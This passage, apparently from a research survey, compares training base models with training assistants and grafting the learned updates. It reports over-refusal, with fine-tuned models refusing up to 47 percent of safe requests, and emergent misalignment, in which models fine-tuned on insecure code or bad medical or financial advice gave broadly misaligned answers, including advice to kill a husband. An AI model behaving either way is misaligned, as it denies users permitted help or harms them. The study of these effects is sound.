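Post-training has several stages, so the advantage of grafting might come from any earlier checkpoint, not just the base model. The Olmo 3 developers published their intermediate checkpoints, which let Nutter and colleagues test this with the 32-billion-parameter model. They trained an update for the animal welfare habit at four points: before post-training, after demonstrations, after preference training, and at the end, on the ordinary assistant. Then they added each update to every checkpoint.

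Of the four updates applied to the finished assistant, only the one from before post-training kept preferences consistent. Decisiveness was 63.4 with that update and 61.3 with no update, but between 31.9 and 44.2 with the other three. The gap between real and made-up things was 69.5 with that update and 72.1 with no update, but between 41.8 and 48.7 with the other three.

Moving an update to a checkpoint where it wasn't learned doesn't make it harmless. The update learned after training on demonstrations did about as much damage to the finished assistant as one learned on the assistant itself. These documents disrupt a model once it has first learned from demonstrations. The result doesn't settle what changes at that point, because the checkpoint before post-training is also the furthest from the finished assistant.

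The model also learned less from the early update. Its expression score was 42.4, compared with 57.0 for direct training. The difference in belief was larger. When a judge read the models' own answers, the directly trained model treated the invented entities from the documents as real 90 percent of the time, and the grafted model never did. The grafted model could easily keep its preferences because it had hardly taken in the documents.

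The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering is a fairer test, because the graft expressed the habit nearly as strongly there, at 51.0 compared with 55.1. With the graft, the model's decisiveness was 35.3, slightly above the untouched model's 33.2, while the updates learned later left it between 18.0 and 21.6. So lower expression can't explain the graft's whole advantage, although it probably explains some of it on the ordinary assistant.

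### Emergent misalignment from both starting points

Some narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to have him killed. This differs from harmless data weakening refusals, because the training data are plainly bad and the fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. It is relevant here because researchers have tested it in both base models and assistants.

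Nutter and colleagues trained the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice and, separately, on risky financial advice. Both versions received the same conversations in the same chat template, with three seeds each. They then asked each model eight harmless questions 100 times. Direct training on the medical data made 15.0 percent of answers misaligned, and direct training on the financial data made 17.0 percent misaligned. For the grafts, the rates were 0.13 percent and zero.

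The grafts had still learned the behaviour. The team multiplied the update by a strength $\alpha$, giving weights $\theta_A + \alpha\Delta_B$. The graft's rate reached 15.8 percent with the medical data at three times the normal strength, about the same as direct training, and 12.2 percent with the financial data at 2.5 times, somewhat less than direct training. Answers mostly stayed coherent at these strengths. Too little training didn't cause the weak effect at normal strength, since the update from the base model was slightly larger than the one from the assistant, and training it for three epochs instead of one made no difference at that strength. Nutter and colleagues think the update acts weakly because it was fitted to one set of weights and used on another. They saw this mismatch with other chat data too, but not with documents.

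This complicates the results for harmless demonstrations. If a graft of chat data has only a fraction of its full effect, it might preserve an assistant's abilities because it changes the assistant so little. Wu and colleagues tested this indirectly with Llama-3.1-8B. Its mathematics average rose from 56.2 without the update to 59.5 at normal strength, stayed near that level up to 1.5 times normal strength, and fell to 57.9 at double strength. Normal strength therefore gave nearly all the benefit for mathematics. It may not do so for style, and the kitchen firm might find that the grafted assistant answers no more like its staff than the original assistant.

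Nutter and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training, because the base model can already generalize wrongly from the training data. This goes slightly beyond their experiment, since the base model learned the update but the misaligned answers came from an assistant with that update applied.

The misaligned assistants in one study behaved somewhat like their base model, but they had not simply gone back to how it would have answered. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmlessness scores of narrowly trained assistants with those of the pretrained model, question by question. The correlation averaged 0.30 on 1,414 everyday questions and was also 0.30 on 320 questions about harmful subjects. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between questions.

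### Base models tested without the assistant's weights

A grafted model is still an assistant because it has all of the assistant's weights plus a small update. It can take turns in a conversation and refuse harmful requests even if the new data taught it neither. Scores for grafted models therefore show which model it is best to train the update on, but not how the kitchen firm's model would behave if the firm trained the base model and used it directly.

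Betley and colleagues trained both the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The trained base model answered every question with code, even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, much as the base model trained on chess games answered nearly everything with moves. To get usable answers, Betley and colleagues placed each question inside a program for a small web application and had the model fill in the reply.

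In that setting, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code. The rate was also higher than for assistants trained on the same insecure code and tested the same way. This is the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training, and it suggests that post-training may protect a model a little. The size of the difference is less certain, because insecure code and misaligned answers can be hard to tell apart. For example, one model wrote a line of code that would make a web page display "join my cult", which could be classed as either. The researchers tightened their filters and checked the remaining answers by hand, but they advise caution about the absolute rates.

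Wu and colleagues published one comparison of ordinary skills that includes a trained base model used by itself. They trained the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 examples of medical reasoning. The scores are percentages.

| Medical test | Assistant | Assistant, trained | Base | Base, trained | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, medical questions | 23.9 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
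| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 25.2 | 24.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| MedMCQA | 30.2 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 32.4 |
| MedQA | 26.0 | 25.6 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| PubMedQA | 55.9 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 34.9 |

The trained base model had a lower average than the trained assistant, but it did better on three of the five tests. Most of the gap came from MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten answer choices and the base model scored close to chance. The format of that test may have hurt its score more than the medicine did. Training helped the base model and hurt the assistant, but both effects were small for a model this weak. Neither version matched the graft, which combined what the base model learned with the assistant's ability to use it.

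An experiment with much more training found little difference between starting from a base model and starting from an assistant. The developers of a large scientific model planned to build on Qwen3 and first compared the two options on a small model. They fine-tuned both the base model and the assistant, with and without further pretraining beforehand. The assistant did better in coding, and results in other subjects were similar. The developers suggest that post-training had taught the assistant new coding skills, while in other subjects it had mainly brought out what the base model could already do.

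They also checked whether the assistant's narrower range of answers would hinder later reinforcement learning, which depends on a model trying different solutions. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of that variety, was 0.15 on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.19 for the base model. The developers thought they could compensate for a gap of that size by adjusting the settings. Some of the gap may come from further pretraining, which the assistant in that comparison had received and the base model had not. Still, the assistant learned just as well with enough training, which is evidence against the claim that base models are better learners.

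### Refusals after the same training

The kitchen firm most needs a study that trains a base model and its assistant on the same harmless demonstrations, tests each trained model on its own, and counts refusals. There seems to be no published study of this kind. *Chat Vector* comes closest. Huang and colleagues trained the base and assistant versions of Llama-2-13B on the same data, 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text and about 80,000 demonstrations, then tested each on 200 risky prompts in each of seven categories. A GPT-3.5 model judged the replies. The last column shows the results of adding the chat vector to the trained base model.

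| Unsafe replies to prompts about | Started from base | Started from assistant | Base plus chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Crimes and illegal activities | 37.5% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Ethics | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

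The model that started as an assistant was far safer on insults and crimes, so it kept much of its alignment through billions of tokens of new training. Adding the chat vector at the end worked even better in nearly every category, which fits the idea that an assistant loses some of its alignment when it is trained further. The size of that loss is unclear because Huang and colleagues did not include the original assistant in this test.

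The training examples may matter as much as the starting model. The same test included Chinese-Alpaca-13B, which other developers had fine-tuned from a Chinese base model. Without any chat vector, it gave unsafe replies to 5.0 percent of the prompts about insults and 3.0 percent of those about crimes. A base model can evidently become quite safe with suitable training data, which agrees with the experiments that added a few hundred safety examples.

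Nutter and colleagues also counted refusals using XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar. Training on their documents made models refuse more. In the finished Olmo 3 assistant, direct training on the animal welfare documents raised refusals of unsafe requests from 87.0 to 96.0 percent, and refusals of safe ones from 3.2 to 10.8 percent. Grafting raised them to 90.5 and 3.6 percent. Refusals of safe requests rose much more in the Qwen3 models that the team had post-trained itself, from 5.0 to 47.0 percent with direct training and to 31.8 percent with grafting.

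The model trained on the documents before its demonstrations refused 82.0 percent of unsafe requests and 7.4 percent of safe ones, close to the control's 82.2 and 5.0 percent. In that case, the later post-training determined the refusal behaviour, and the documents barely affected it. But the documents were about an AI with strong values, not a company's answers to customers, so the result is little evidence of whether grafting harmless demonstrations would protect refusals. Wu and colleagues grafted such demonstrations but tested only mathematics, coding and knowledge.

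A proper comparison would need more than one run of each kind. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, three runs with the same assistant and data but different seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. The comparison would also need several pairs of models, because released assistants vary so much. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests before any further fine-tuning. They ran their main experiments on base models, where researchers control nearly all of the safety training.
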